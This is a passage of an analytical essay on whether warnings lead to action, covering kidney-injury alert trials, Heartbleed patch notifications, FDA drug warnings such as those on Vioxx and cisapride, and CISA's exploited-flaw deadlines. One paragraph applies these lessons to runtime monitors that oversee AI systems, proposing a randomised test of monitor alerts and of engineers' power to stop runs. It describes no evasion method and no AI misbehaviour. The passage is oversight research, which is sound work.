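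The finding could still be due to chance. The team had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they sorted them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Adjusting for differences between patients cut the increase in the risk of death from 82% to 58%. But the death rate at the two hospitals two years earlier was also 8.6%, so the control group's rate does not seem to have been unusually low. The team treat the result as a hypothesis for others to test. The hospitals' ethics boards had let the trial go ahead without patients' consent because an alert seemed to carry almost no risk. If the finding is right, the theorem that information can never have negative value does not hold on a busy ward, where even reading an alert takes attention away from something else.

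Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, then tested an alert with an action attached, aimed at three types of drug that can harm injured kidneys. Wilson (2025), in *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*, gives the results for the 2023 trial's 5,060 patients. Doctors who saw the alert stopped these drugs more often. With the alert, 10.0% of patients died and 18.8% had their injury worsen, compared with 11.2% and 20.0% without it, but both differences could be due to chance. Patients taking one of the three types, a class of stomach-acid drugs, may have benefited, though Wilson says this could be a false positive.

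Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an alert combined with a set of recommended steps in a trial of 2,208 patients in China. Doctors diagnosed the condition more often and took more action to treat it, but patients' outcomes did not improve.

Results in the wider literature are slightly better for alerts. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but they were associated with a lower risk of the injury getting worse. They were also associated with more dialysis, which could mean either better treatment or unnecessary treatment.

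### Adding a kidney action team

A doctor who sees an alert still has to work out what to do. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (*JAMA*, 2024), Aklilu, Menez and colleagues gave that job to specialists. When a patient at one of seven American hospitals had acute kidney injury, software alerted a "kidney action team" of a physician and a pharmacist. The team read the patient's chart and, usually within an hour, wrote personal recommendations, such as ordering a urine test or lowering the dose of a drug. The researchers then randomly assigned the patient to one of two groups, and only one group's doctors received the recommendations.

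Among the 4,003 patients, death, dialysis or a more severe injury occurred in 19.8% of those whose doctors received the advice, compared with 18.4% of those whose doctors did not. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the advice helped.

Because the team wrote advice for everyone, the researchers could also count how often doctors did the recommended thing without being told. They carried out 24.3% of the withheld recommendations within 24 hours, and 33.8% of the delivered ones. Wilson breaks these figures down by type:

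| Type of recommendation | Carried out when delivered | Carried out when withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and monitoring | 30% | 16% |
| Medication | 43% | 27% |
| Fluids | 30% | 28% |
| Potassium | 46% | 51% |
| Acid–base balance | 35% | 37% |

The advice led to more tests and more changes of medication. It made no clear difference to the other three types of action, which doctors may have been managing as they saw fit. Overall, it produced about one extra action for every three patients. To lower the rate of bad outcomes by two percentage points, each extra action would have had to lower a patient's risk by about six points, which is a large effect to expect from a urine test.

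The trial therefore leaves open whether the recommended treatments do little for an injury that has already begun or would have helped if doctors had followed more of them. The kidney action team had the knowledge and time to respond but not the authority. It could only advise the doctors who did, and they ignored two thirds of its recommendations. Yet 147 of the 188 clinicians who answered a survey called the advice helpful, so users' approval of a warning system is a poor guide to whether it works.

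Wilson proposes that an alert can work only if doctors are unaware of the problem, would care about it, have something specific to do about it, and change the outcome by doing it. For kidney injury, Wilson thinks the main barriers are the last two conditions, which match the fourth and sixth links in the chain from signal to outcome.

*Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial of intervening before the injury began. A machine-learning program identified patients at risk at a Chicago hospital, and a kidney specialist then examined half of them and spoke to their doctors in person. The predictions were sound, since 39% of the 180 patients developed kidney injury. But the visits did not prevent it, as 42% of the patients the specialist examined developed an injury, against 36% of the others.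 With so few patients, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

Doctors again did not follow much of the advice. They fully followed 41% of the specialists' recommendations about drugs, fluids and blood pressure support. Doctors in the control group who had asked for a specialist themselves followed 68% of such recommendations, though there were only 22. Churpek and colleagues suggest that advice about an injury that has not happened yet may seem less urgent.

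BigpAK-2, published in 2025, enrolled 1,180 surgical patients whose urine tests had shown that they were at risk of kidney injury. Every patient had the same warning sign, so the trial tested the response to the warning rather than the warning itself. It assigned half of the patients to a set of protective steps, such as avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys. Staff followed the full set for 47% of these patients, compared with 5% of the control group. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 14.4% of the patients assigned to the steps and 22.3% of the control group, so the programme prevented it in about one patient in 13.

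BigpAK-2 changed what staff did far more than the kidney action team had, which probably explains part of the difference in results. Its patients also differed in that they had just had surgery, and staff could intervene before the injury began. One success among several failures makes it harder to argue that kidney injury is simply untreatable, but it does not prove that better compliance would make the other programmes work.

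### Warnings to the owners of vulnerable computers

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read secret keys from a server's memory, became public in April 2014. A patch was available and the flaw was heavily publicised, but three weeks later researchers scanned the internet and still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They excluded the 56% that were embedded devices (computers built into other equipment) because their operators probably could not install a patch.

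The team found contact addresses for 4,648 network operators, covering most of the remaining machines, and split the operators at random into two halves. They emailed the first half on 28 April, listing each operator's vulnerable machines and linking to a repair guide, and the second half on 7 May. A day after the first emails, 20.6% of the operators emailed had begun patching, compared with 10.8% of those not yet emailed. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the email had raised the number of operators who had begun patching by 47%.

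These figures slightly overstate how much operators patched, because the team counted anyone who had patched at least one machine on the list. The trial also had an unwarned group for only nine days. Once the second half of the operators received their emails, they caught up, and both halves levelled off at about 57%. The trial therefore cannot show whether the emails led operators to patch who would never have done so, or only led them to patch sooner.

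All seventeen operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed and had done something about it. When asked why some of their machines were still vulnerable, most said either that they did not directly control those machines or that their own scans had missed them. The email helped the operators whose scans had missed machines because it told them where to look. Operators who did not control the machines could only pass the warning on to someone who did.

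Later trials that warned about other security flaws had weaker results. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) began with a list of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites and tested several ways of reaching their owners. Its published summary reports that only 2,064 of the 35,832 warnings (5.8%) arrived. When an owner read one, the chance of a repair was about 40%. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable, and the improvement over the control group was real but marginal.

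If 40% of the owners who received a warning repaired their sites, about 830 sites were repaired. If every warning had arrived and had been as effective, the total would have been more than 14,000. In practice it would probably have been lower, because owners who read their messages are likely to be more careful than those who do not. Even so, finding every vulnerable site on the internet would not have helped much, because the researchers had no reliable way to tell the owners.

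*Make notifications great again*, which covers several campaigns about badly configured servers, lists other ways a warning can fail. Researchers may not be able to find out whom to contact, and the recipient may distrust, overlook or misunderstand the message. All these problems grow with the number of warnings.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) then notified thousands of organisations to learn which features of a warning matter most, in *You've Got Vulnerability*. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sum up this early work by saying that warnings help a significant fraction of operators but leave the vast majority of systems unpatched. To find out why, they ran a further experiment on more than 24,000 web domains. For a small part of it, they used postal addresses, phone numbers and social media accounts that they had looked up by hand. The review *Effective Notification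 Campaigns on the Web* (2020) notes that these sometimes did better than other channels, but that 364 messages spread over ten groups are too few for general conclusions. It also reports that in some studies more than half of the emails bounced.

*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) compared letters with emails and found that letters did better. Some of the letters and some of the emails also described a possible attack, on the theory that a vivid danger would motivate people. Every message included a link to a tool that recipients could use to check whether their repair had worked.

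Warnings can also go through an organisation that already has a relationship with the owners. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a campaign that warned 168 national computer security teams about a flaw in the servers that handle internet names. About 2% of the teams replied that acting on it was outside their mandate. After three rounds of warnings, operators had fixed about 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable servers. These rates are higher than in earlier studies, but the campaign had no control group, and some of the repairs would have happened anyway.

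All of these methods leave the decision with the owner. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied a stronger one, which quarantines the vulnerable machine until its owner repairs it. They chose it because owners had proved hard to reach, and hard to motivate once reached. Quarantine addresses both problems, since an owner who loses the connection will notice and has a reason to repair the machine. It also turns the warning into paired detection, because someone other than the owner can now limit the danger.

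### Why owners could respond when doctors could not

An owner who reads a warning can often fix the flaw the same day by installing the patch. A doctor who reads a kidney alert has a patient who could have any of many underlying problems, most of which have no proven remedy. The owner also learns something new, such as the address of a forgotten server, while the doctor has often already noticed the kidney injury. A warning that reaches an owner is therefore more likely to change what happens than an alert that reaches a doctor, although far fewer owners than doctors receive their warnings.

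The embedded devices in the Heartbleed scan show that the difference comes from people's situation, not their profession. The owners of these devices were in much the same position as the doctors. The researchers expected that emailing the owners would be pointless, so they did not do it.

The trials also measured different things. The kidney researchers counted harms to patients, namely deaths and dialysis. The computer researchers counted machines that were still vulnerable, and nobody knows how many break-ins their warnings prevented. Many unpatched machines are never attacked, and attackers may have stolen data from others before they were patched. People began scanning for servers with the Heartbleed flaw within 22 hours of its disclosure, almost three weeks before the first warning emails went out. Patching a server didn't secure keys that had already been stolen, so security experts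 advised owners to replace their keys and the matching certificates. Among popular websites that were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, only about 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same key.

The kidney alerts would also have looked like a modest success if the researchers had measured only what doctors did, since doctors ordered more tests and stopped more drugs. Patching is better evidence of reduced harm than a urine test, because a closed flaw cannot be exploited again. But it is still indirect evidence, and the number of break-ins avoided could be much smaller than the number of machines repaired. The same uncertainty applies on a larger scale to official lists of flaws that attackers are exploiting, which have no control group for comparison.

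None of these trials tested human oversight of AI systems, and their figures should not be used to predict how often an engineer will act on an alert from a runtime monitor. Their method would be easier to apply to AI. Following the 2021 kidney trial, a company could have its monitor log every alert but show engineers only a random half, then compare the damage in the two sets of runs. It would have to exclude from the trial any danger too serious to leave unaddressed. If it also gave a random half of its engineers the power to stop a run, it could measure the effects of the alert and the power to act separately, which neither the kidney trials nor the Heartbleed experiment could do.

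## Before-and-after studies of drug safety warnings

A drug regulator usually sends a safety warning to every doctor in the country at once, so studies of these warnings, unlike the kidney trials, have no unwarned group for comparison. Researchers instead compare prescriptions, and occasionally deaths, before and after the warning. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it covers decades of decisions about drugs that millions of people took. In some of those cases the regulator knew about a danger but had no power to order the remedy it wanted, while in others it had the power but did not use it.

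### How a report becomes a warning

Trials before approval are often too small to reveal rare side effects and too short to reveal ones that take a long time to appear. Pharmacovigilance therefore relies heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, pharmacists and patients submit when they suspect a drug has caused harm. French law has required doctors to report since 1984, according to *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance*. In the United States, reporting is voluntary for doctors, but manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days about any serious side effect that is not on the drug's label, according to *Drug Safety* (2006), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog.

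*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. The reports that are filed also leave out how many people took the drug without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate how common a side effect is.

Analysts partly avoid this problem by comparing a drug's reports with all the reports in the database. Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 reports, of which 10,000 (1%) mention a heart attack and 2,000 concern drug X. If X had no connection with heart attacks, about 1% of its reports, or 20, would mention one. If 100 of its reports mention one, the reporting ratio is 100 ÷ 20 = 5, and analysts call the reporting disproportionate. Under-reporting does not change the ratio if people under-report all drugs and all reactions to the same degree.

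In practice, the ratio of adverse event reports can change for reasons other than a drug's risk. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* calculates a ratio of 17.85 for heart attacks and the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). But after a medical journal published evidence of the danger, the number of reports from doctors stayed level while reports from lawyers grew substantially. Lawsuits can therefore raise a ratio even if heart attacks don't increase. Reports can also understate a drug's risk when the illness is common, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack may not think to blame an arthritis pill.

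A high ratio is only a signal, and somebody has to assess it. At the FDA in the early 2000s, the Office of Drug Safety did this. Its staff read the individual cases, looked for other explanations and estimated how often the reaction occurred among users. They then wrote to the Office of New Drugs, a much larger office that had approved the drug and now decided what to do. That office could seek new wording on the label, a boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American prescription drug), limits on who could receive the drug, or its withdrawal from sale. Manufacturers usually announced label changes in a "Dear Healthcare Professional" letter.

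GAO found no established criteria for choosing among these measures. The safety office's main division completed about 600 assessments in the 2004 financial year, but the office kept no record of which actions its staff had recommended or whether anyone had taken them. Several staff told the auditors that their assessments fell into a "black hole". The FDA replied that the two offices were equal partners and that they rarely disagreed about what to present to its outside advisers.

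### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Suppose doctors write 100 prescriptions for a drug in one month and two fewer each month after that. After a year, the regulator issues a warning that has no effect on prescribing. The monthly average is 89 in the year before the warning and 65 in the year after, so comparing the two averages would suggest that the warning cut prescriptions by 27%.

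Researchers can avoid this mistake with an interrupted time series, which measures the trend before the warning and tests whether the level or slope changed afterwards. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) used this method on ten years of data from 87 Scottish medical practices to compare two British warnings, issued in 2004 and 2009, that differed in content and distribution. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, which evaluated a letter to doctors about the bladder drug mirabegron, notes that studies with this design tend to report smaller or more mixed effects than simple before-and-after comparisons do.

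Even a time series cannot separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events at about the same time. Canadian use of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone peaked in May 2007, the month a medical journal linked the drug to heart attacks. Use had fallen substantially by October, before the official warning in November. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* could not determine whether the warning added to the decline. Press coverage, new treatment guidelines and changes in marketing can all reduce a drug's use. A study of one drug also misses what patients took instead, which may have been safer or more dangerous.

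### Cisapride

The heartburn drug cisapride, sold in the United States as Propulsid, could disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. The risk was greatest for people who had certain illnesses, such as heart disease, or took certain other medicines. The FDA approved the drug in July 1993 and learned of the problem by January 1995. That year, a list of medicines that patients should not take with cisapride was added to the label, followed by a boxed warning. In October, the manufacturer wrote to doctors. At one large health insurer in New England, the letter had no discernible effect on how often patients received cisapride with the listed medicines.

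In 1997 the FDA set up a task force. By December the medical officer responsible for cisapride had concluded that the drug should come off the market, and some colleagues agreed. The agency instead decided to negotiate a stronger label. In June 1998 a new boxed warning said that people with heart disease and other predisposing illnesses should not take cisapride, and the manufacturer sent another letter.

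*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before the cisapride warning with the year after it, using the records of two private health plans and one state's Medicaid programme (public insurance for people on low incomes). In the first year, 26%, 30% and 60% of cisapride users at the three sites should not have been taking the drug, according to its label. In the second year, the shares were 24%, 28% and 58%, or only about 450 fewer people among 22,459 users. These patients' doctors could easily have stopped the drug, so a lack of authority does not explain why the warning failed.

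The 1998 warning looks more effective in the New England insurer's records. After it, the number of times patients collected cisapride and a forbidden medicine on the same day fell by 66%. Smalley and colleagues had also counted patients whose illnesses made cisapride dangerous, which a pharmacist may not know about. Dangerous combinations are easier to catch because both medicines usually came from the same pharmacy, and in 1998 the authorities had also alerted the organisations that supply pharmacies with information about drug interactions. The warning could therefore reach someone who saw both prescriptions and could query them. There was also much more publicity than in 1995, so nobody can be sure how much of the fall was due to the pharmacies.

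The FDA and the manufacturer revised the label again in June 1999 and January 2000, and the agency scheduled a public meeting about the drug for April. In March the manufacturer agreed to end general sale by 14 July 2000, and the FDA cancelled the meeting. Once general sale ended, patients could get cisapride only through a restricted programme. By the end of 1999 the FDA had received reports of 80 deaths associated with the drug. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counted another 23 since the start of 2000 in its *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)* and complained that the drug was still on sale.

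After the 1998 warning, the share of users who should not have been taking cisapride fell by only about two percentage points. Ending general sale stopped almost everyone from taking the drug, and did not rely on many people reading a label. The number of lives saved is less certain, because a reported death does not prove that the drug caused it.

### What followed other American warnings

Dusetzina (2011), in *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*, presented a review of 49 studies of FDA warnings about 16 drugs or types of drug, which appeared in full in 2012. The effect depended heavily on what the warning asked doctors to do:

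| Advice in the warning | What usually followed |
|---|---|
| Test or watch patients more closely | A small or short-lived increase in testing, and often less use of the drug |
| Do not combine the drug with certain others | Fewer such combinations, but often only after a year or more, or after repeated warnings |
| Do not give the drug to certain groups | A large fall in those groups and a smaller fall among patients who were not at risk |
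| Take general care | Responses that varied widely from drug to drug |

Advice to monitor patients had the weakest effect, probably because it creates the most work. Someone has to order the tests, read the results and call the patient back, and a warning provides no staff to do this. Prescribing a different drug takes no extra time. Doctors switched faster when an alternative existed, and they changed prescriptions more for new patients than for existing ones. Most doctors and patients did not know what a particular warning recommended.

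Most of the evidence covers prescribing rather than what happened to patients afterward. Only one of the 49 studies used death records. The review excluded studies of market withdrawals, so its results can't be used to compare warnings with withdrawals.

A warning can also do harm when people follow it, because an organisation that acts quickly on signals will also act quickly on false ones. After the FDA raised concerns about psychiatric side effects of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, the health system for US military veterans added its own precautions and its doctors prescribed less varenicline. Use in Medicaid fell by 38%. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* concludes that the fall may have harmed public health, because smoking is dangerous, though it could not separate the FDA's influence from the veterans' system's own measures or from national trends. A trial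 of about 8,000 smokers later found no significant increase in serious psychiatric side effects, and the FDA removed its boxed warning in 2016.

### The disputed aftermath of the antidepressant warnings

In short trials, children and adolescents on antidepressants were about twice as likely as those on a placebo to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives the ratio as 1.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98. None of the young people in the trials died by suicide. The FDA issued an advisory in 2003, ordered a boxed warning in October 2004, and extended the boxed warning to young adults in 2007.

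FDA staff disagreed about how soon to act. In early 2004, an epidemiologist in the Office of Drug Safety judged the evidence good enough to discourage the use of all but one antidepressant in depressed children while further analysis continued. The Office of New Drugs thought this was premature and did not let him present his findings in detail to the FDA's outside advisers that February. Two senior FDA directors later told GAO that restricting his presentation had been a mistake.

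The warnings were meant to make doctors watch young patients more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) found 34 studies of what happened next and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one measured whether doctors watched for suicidal thoughts more often, and found no evidence of an increase. Several of the 11 found that young people received less mental health care after the warnings. Suicide deaths then increased markedly, as did poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a stand-in for suicide attempts. The review recommends that the FDA reconsider the warnings.

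*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) had already defended the warning and disputed the claim that it led to more suicides. Much of the case that the warning caused harm rests on ecological studies, which compare trends in whole populations. Such a study can show that prescriptions fell while suicides rose, but not whether the people who died were the ones who went untreated. The Australian paper makes a similar criticism of an influential study that linked a 22% fall in prescriptions to youth suicides. Wayne Goodman, who chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the boxed warning, co-wrote a commentary on *Duty to Warn* (Goodman and Storch, 2020) that praises its analysis but points out that its conclusions also rest mostly on correlations.

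The dispute continues. On 15 October 2026 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced in *Antidepressants* (2026) a new boxed warning for the leaflets in antidepressant packets and a card for patients. Patients and bereaved families had told it that the existing leaflets did not make the risks clear enough. Six days later the American psychiatrists George Dawson and Pies argued in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (2026) that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among the young.

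The fall in care is better supported than the rise in deaths, because several studies found it and it followed directly from doctors' and patients' decisions. The finding that monitoring did not increase rests on one study, but it fits the pattern in Dusetzina's review. If the critics are right about the deaths, the warning did more harm than no warning would have. Even if its defenders are right, the warning informed families about a real risk but did not lead to the closer monitoring it recommended.

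### Rofecoxib from approval to withdrawal

The FDA approved rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. It was expected to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. Kweder, the deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, told a Senate hearing in November 2004 that trials on about 5,000 patients before approval had shown no extra heart attacks or strokes. Graham, a scientist from the Office of Drug Safety, disagreed at the same hearing and said that one early Merck study had found nearly seven times the usual risk of a heart attack (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

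In March 2000 Merck completed VIGOR, a trial that compared a high dose of Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The trial had no placebo group because the patients had rheumatoid arthritis and would have suffered without pain relief. The result could therefore mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and Merck said that naproxen had prevented them.

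Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000, and the agency's outside advisers discussed them in February 2001. That year the safety office also searched the spontaneous reports. It concluded that it could not tell from them whether Vioxx had caused the heart attacks, since many arthritis patients are old and heart attacks are common at that age.

The label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results. Grassley (2004), the senator who chaired the hearing, said that Merck had marketed the drug aggressively during those months and that the FDA seemed to have let itself be manipulated by the company. The new label described the heart attacks in VIGOR and advised against long-term use of the high dose, but did not put this information under "Warnings". Graham testified that doctors kept prescribing the high dose as often as before.

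Graham had meanwhile begun a study of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan. By August 2004 it had found that patients on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death of patients on Celebrex, a competing drug. For low-dose Vioxx, the risk was 1.5 times as high as for Celebrex. Graham concluded that nobody should take the high dose. He told the Senate that managers had pressed him to change this conclusion, and that on 22 September one of them called the study "a scientific rumor". Kweder said that colleagues had raised ordinary scientific questions and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily.

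Merck withdrew Vioxx because of a different trial, which was testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. Unlike the earlier trial, this one had a placebo group. Patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes from 18 months onwards, and the trial's safety board decided to halt it. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004, told officials the next day that it would withdraw the drug, and did so worldwide on 30 September.

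Over 80 million people had taken Vioxx. Graham estimated it had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, of which 30% to 40% were probably fatal. He applied the risks from Merck's trials to American patients in general. The Kaiser study gave a lower estimate of nearly 28,000. If the harm was spread evenly over the 64 months that Vioxx was on sale, about four fifths of it came after the FDA had received the VIGOR results.

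An earlier label change might have prevented little of this, if Graham is right that the label made no difference to prescriptions. Withdrawal in 2000 would have prevented most of it, but officials would have had to act on a result with two plausible explanations. A placebo-controlled trial of heart risk could have settled the question sooner. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the FDA to ask for further safety trials, but the agency did not. Kweder said the agency had instead made sure that Merck's existing trials tracked heart problems carefully, and credited this vigilance with the discovery in 2004.

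Two groups were monitoring the safety of Vioxx in 2004. The trial's safety board could stop the trial, and the drug was off the market within days of the board's decision to do so. The Office of Drug Safety had no power to stop anything itself, so it had to persuade the office that had approved Vioxx, which then had to persuade Merck.

### What the FDA could not order before 2007

The FDA could withdraw its approval of a drug, but it rarely did. GAO found that the agency had no explicit authority to order milder measures, such as a label change or limits on distribution, and so had to negotiate these with the manufacturer. Manufacturers agreed to withdraw all ten drugs that left the American market for safety reasons between 2000 and early 2006. With a few exceptions, the FDA also could not require a safety study of a drug already on sale, and companies completed only about a quarter of the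 studies they promised. The agency could not easily fund the missing studies itself, since one long-term trial would have cost $3 million to $7 million and it spent about $1 million a year on outside safety research.

The threat of withdrawal did give officials some leverage. In March 2004 safety staff found that Bextra, another painkiller, carried a risk of severe skin reactions at least eight times that of similar drugs, and they recommended a boxed warning. The Office of New Drugs took about five months to agree. In February 2005 the agency's outside advisers voted by 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on sale. The FDA nevertheless asked its manufacturer to withdraw it two months later, and the manufacturer did. But the power to ban is poorly suited to cases where a drug helps many patients and the evidence against it is uncertain, as was largely true of Vioxx in 2001.

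The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the FDA the powers it had lacked. The agency can now require a manufacturer to run a safety study or trial after approval, as GAO had recommended, and can order a label change. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or object, discussions then normally last up to 30 days, and the FDA has 15 more days to issue an order. Under that timetable, the Vioxx negotiations could have ended within about three months, although part of the 22 months was spent assessing VIGOR, which a negotiation deadline would not have shortened.

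The Act also lets the FDA require a programme of precautions for a dangerous drug. For example, doctors had to obtain formal consent from people with cancer before giving them certain anaemia drugs. There is less evidence about these programmes than about warnings. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of those drugs in American veterans, found no earlier analysis of how a drug's use changed after formal consent became compulsory.

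None of these powers would have helped while officials believed there was no problem. Graham said his managers still saw no safety problem with Vioxx eight days before Merck withdrew it.

### Benfluorex in France

French authorities could have withdrawn benfluorex, sold as Mediator, but left it on sale for years after its danger was known. The drug reached the market in 1976. It was approved for diabetes, but doctors widely prescribed it for weight loss. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* explains that the body converts both benfluorex and the slimming drug fenfluramine into norfenfluramine. In 1997 doctors reported damaged heart valves in 24 women who had taken fenfluramine with another slimming drug, and *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* lists three studies from the following year that supported the link. Fenfluramine left the market worldwide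 in 1997, but benfluorex stayed on sale in France for another 12 years.

French doctors had been legally required to report side effects for 13 years when fenfluramine left the market, so France already had a monitoring system. According to *Pharmacovigilance in perspective*, critics attacked the French medicines agency for keeping benfluorex on the market despite numerous reports of severe reactions, and even though the drug was no longer sold in several other countries. Benfluorex was finally withdrawn on 30 November 2009, and no new law was needed to do it. *New drug regulations in France* gives estimates of 500 to 2,000 deaths from the drug.

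*Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* reports that an official inquiry found that conflicts of interest among the people making regulatory decisions had played a large part in the delay. The government replaced the agency, and in December 2011 parliament passed a law that reorganised the monitoring of medicines. The French system could detect the harm and act on it, but for years nobody made the decision to act, and a stronger duty to report would have sent more reports to the same officials.

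### Delays to withdrawal, and the case for starting with reports

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for every medicine withdrawn from any market since 1950 because of side effects. The median time between the first report of the reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over the decades. Reports of deaths did not always speed up withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), by the same researchers, examined 95 drugs withdrawn after deaths. For 47% of them, more than two years passed between the first reported death and the withdrawal.

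Some of this delay was reasonable. The list contains only drugs that turned out to deserve withdrawal, but regulators also receive first reports about many drugs that turn out to be safe, and they can't tell at the time which are which. However, Onakpoya and colleagues also found that 72% of the withdrawals rested on anecdotal reports (accounts of individual patients). So in most cases regulators eventually acted on the same kind of evidence they had at the start, though presumably more of it.

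That figure is also the best argument for building a monitoring system before anyone has adequate powers to act. Spontaneous reporting is cheap, and it has supplied the evidence for hundreds of withdrawals even though it misses most of the harm and gives the people who file reports no authority over the drug. American law also grew stronger, as people who favour monitoring first would predict. In 1938 Congress required safety information before approval, in 1962 it required proof that drugs work, and in 2007 it gave the FDA the power to order studies and label changes.

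Reports of weaknesses in American drug monitoring did not lead legislators to fix them until many people had been hurt. Graham pointed out that the 1938 law followed about 100 deaths from a medicine made with antifreeze, and that the 1962 law followed thalidomide, which caused birth defects in 5,000 to 10,000 children. The 2007 Act followed Vioxx. By then, reviewers had been reporting weaknesses for more than thirty years, and Graham believed that a panel in the late 1970s had recommended an independent safety office with its own authority.

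Drug monitoring was always backed by some power to intervene. While the FDA negotiated over the labels of cisapride and Vioxx, it could have withdrawn its approval of either drug, and the manufacturers knew it. Even weak reporting was worth building, partly because the reports went to an office that could take a product off the market as a last resort. Where no one has that power, a legislature has to create it before reports can lead to a withdrawal, and in the United States this has happened only after a disaster.

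## Patching records after cyber threats are published

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs several systems that warn organisations about cyberattacks. It publishes a list of software flaws that attackers are using, writes privately to organisations at risk from ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), and runs an automatic feed of technical details about attackers. Only the list of flaws comes with deadlines, and only some of its readers have to meet them. Researchers can therefore compare organisations that have to act on a warning with others that only receive it.

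### What threat intelligence contains

Much threat intelligence consists of indicators, small pieces of evidence that an attack is under way or likely. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives malicious internet addresses and phishing email addresses as examples. Indicators can also describe a flaw, a way around a security measure, or the damage from an attack.

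Most of this information loses its value quickly. An attacker can abandon one internet address and rent another the same day, so a recipient who blocks the old address a week later does not stop the attacker and may cut off the address's next, innocent user. Information about a flaw applies until every machine is patched, but attackers read the same announcements as defenders and, as with Heartbleed, may start looking for vulnerable machines within a day. CISA (2026) warns that artificial intelligence may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. If criminals are already inside a network and preparing to lock its files, a warning may be useful for only a few hours.

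### A list of flaws with deadlines for some

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which dates from November 2021, helps organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Tens of thousands of new flaws are discovered every year, and few organisations can fix them all. According to Bitsight (2024), a company that sells cybersecurity services, CISA created the catalogue partly because attackers were using less than 4% of known flaws. An organisation that starts with those can postpone fixing the rest. But CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, so the catalogue does not protect the first victims.

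CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the order that accompanied the catalogue, paired detection with required action for federal civilian agencies. Each agency had to set up a process for fixing listed flaws by CISA's deadlines, assign people to carry it out, and report its progress. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that there was no penalty for missing a deadline. For companies, local governments and the armed forces, the catalogue was only advice. A CISA official told AFCEA, an association for military and security communications, that CISA's authority extends only to the civilian executive branch.

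SecurityWeek reports, citing CISA figures from 2023, that the number of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. That left federal agencies with 28% of their original level and the others with 69%. If federal agencies would have improved only as much as the others without deadlines, the deadlines removed 59% of the long-lasting flaws that would otherwise have remained (1 − 0.28/0.69).

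That estimate is rough because federal agencies may have had more money or more help from CISA, and they may have started with more neglected flaws, which would make a large percentage fall easier to achieve. CISA was also reporting on its own programme. But the agencies faced no fines, so if the deadlines caused much of the difference, they worked through clear duties and regular reporting. Attendance at Karnataka's health centres also rose without penalties, though only for a time.

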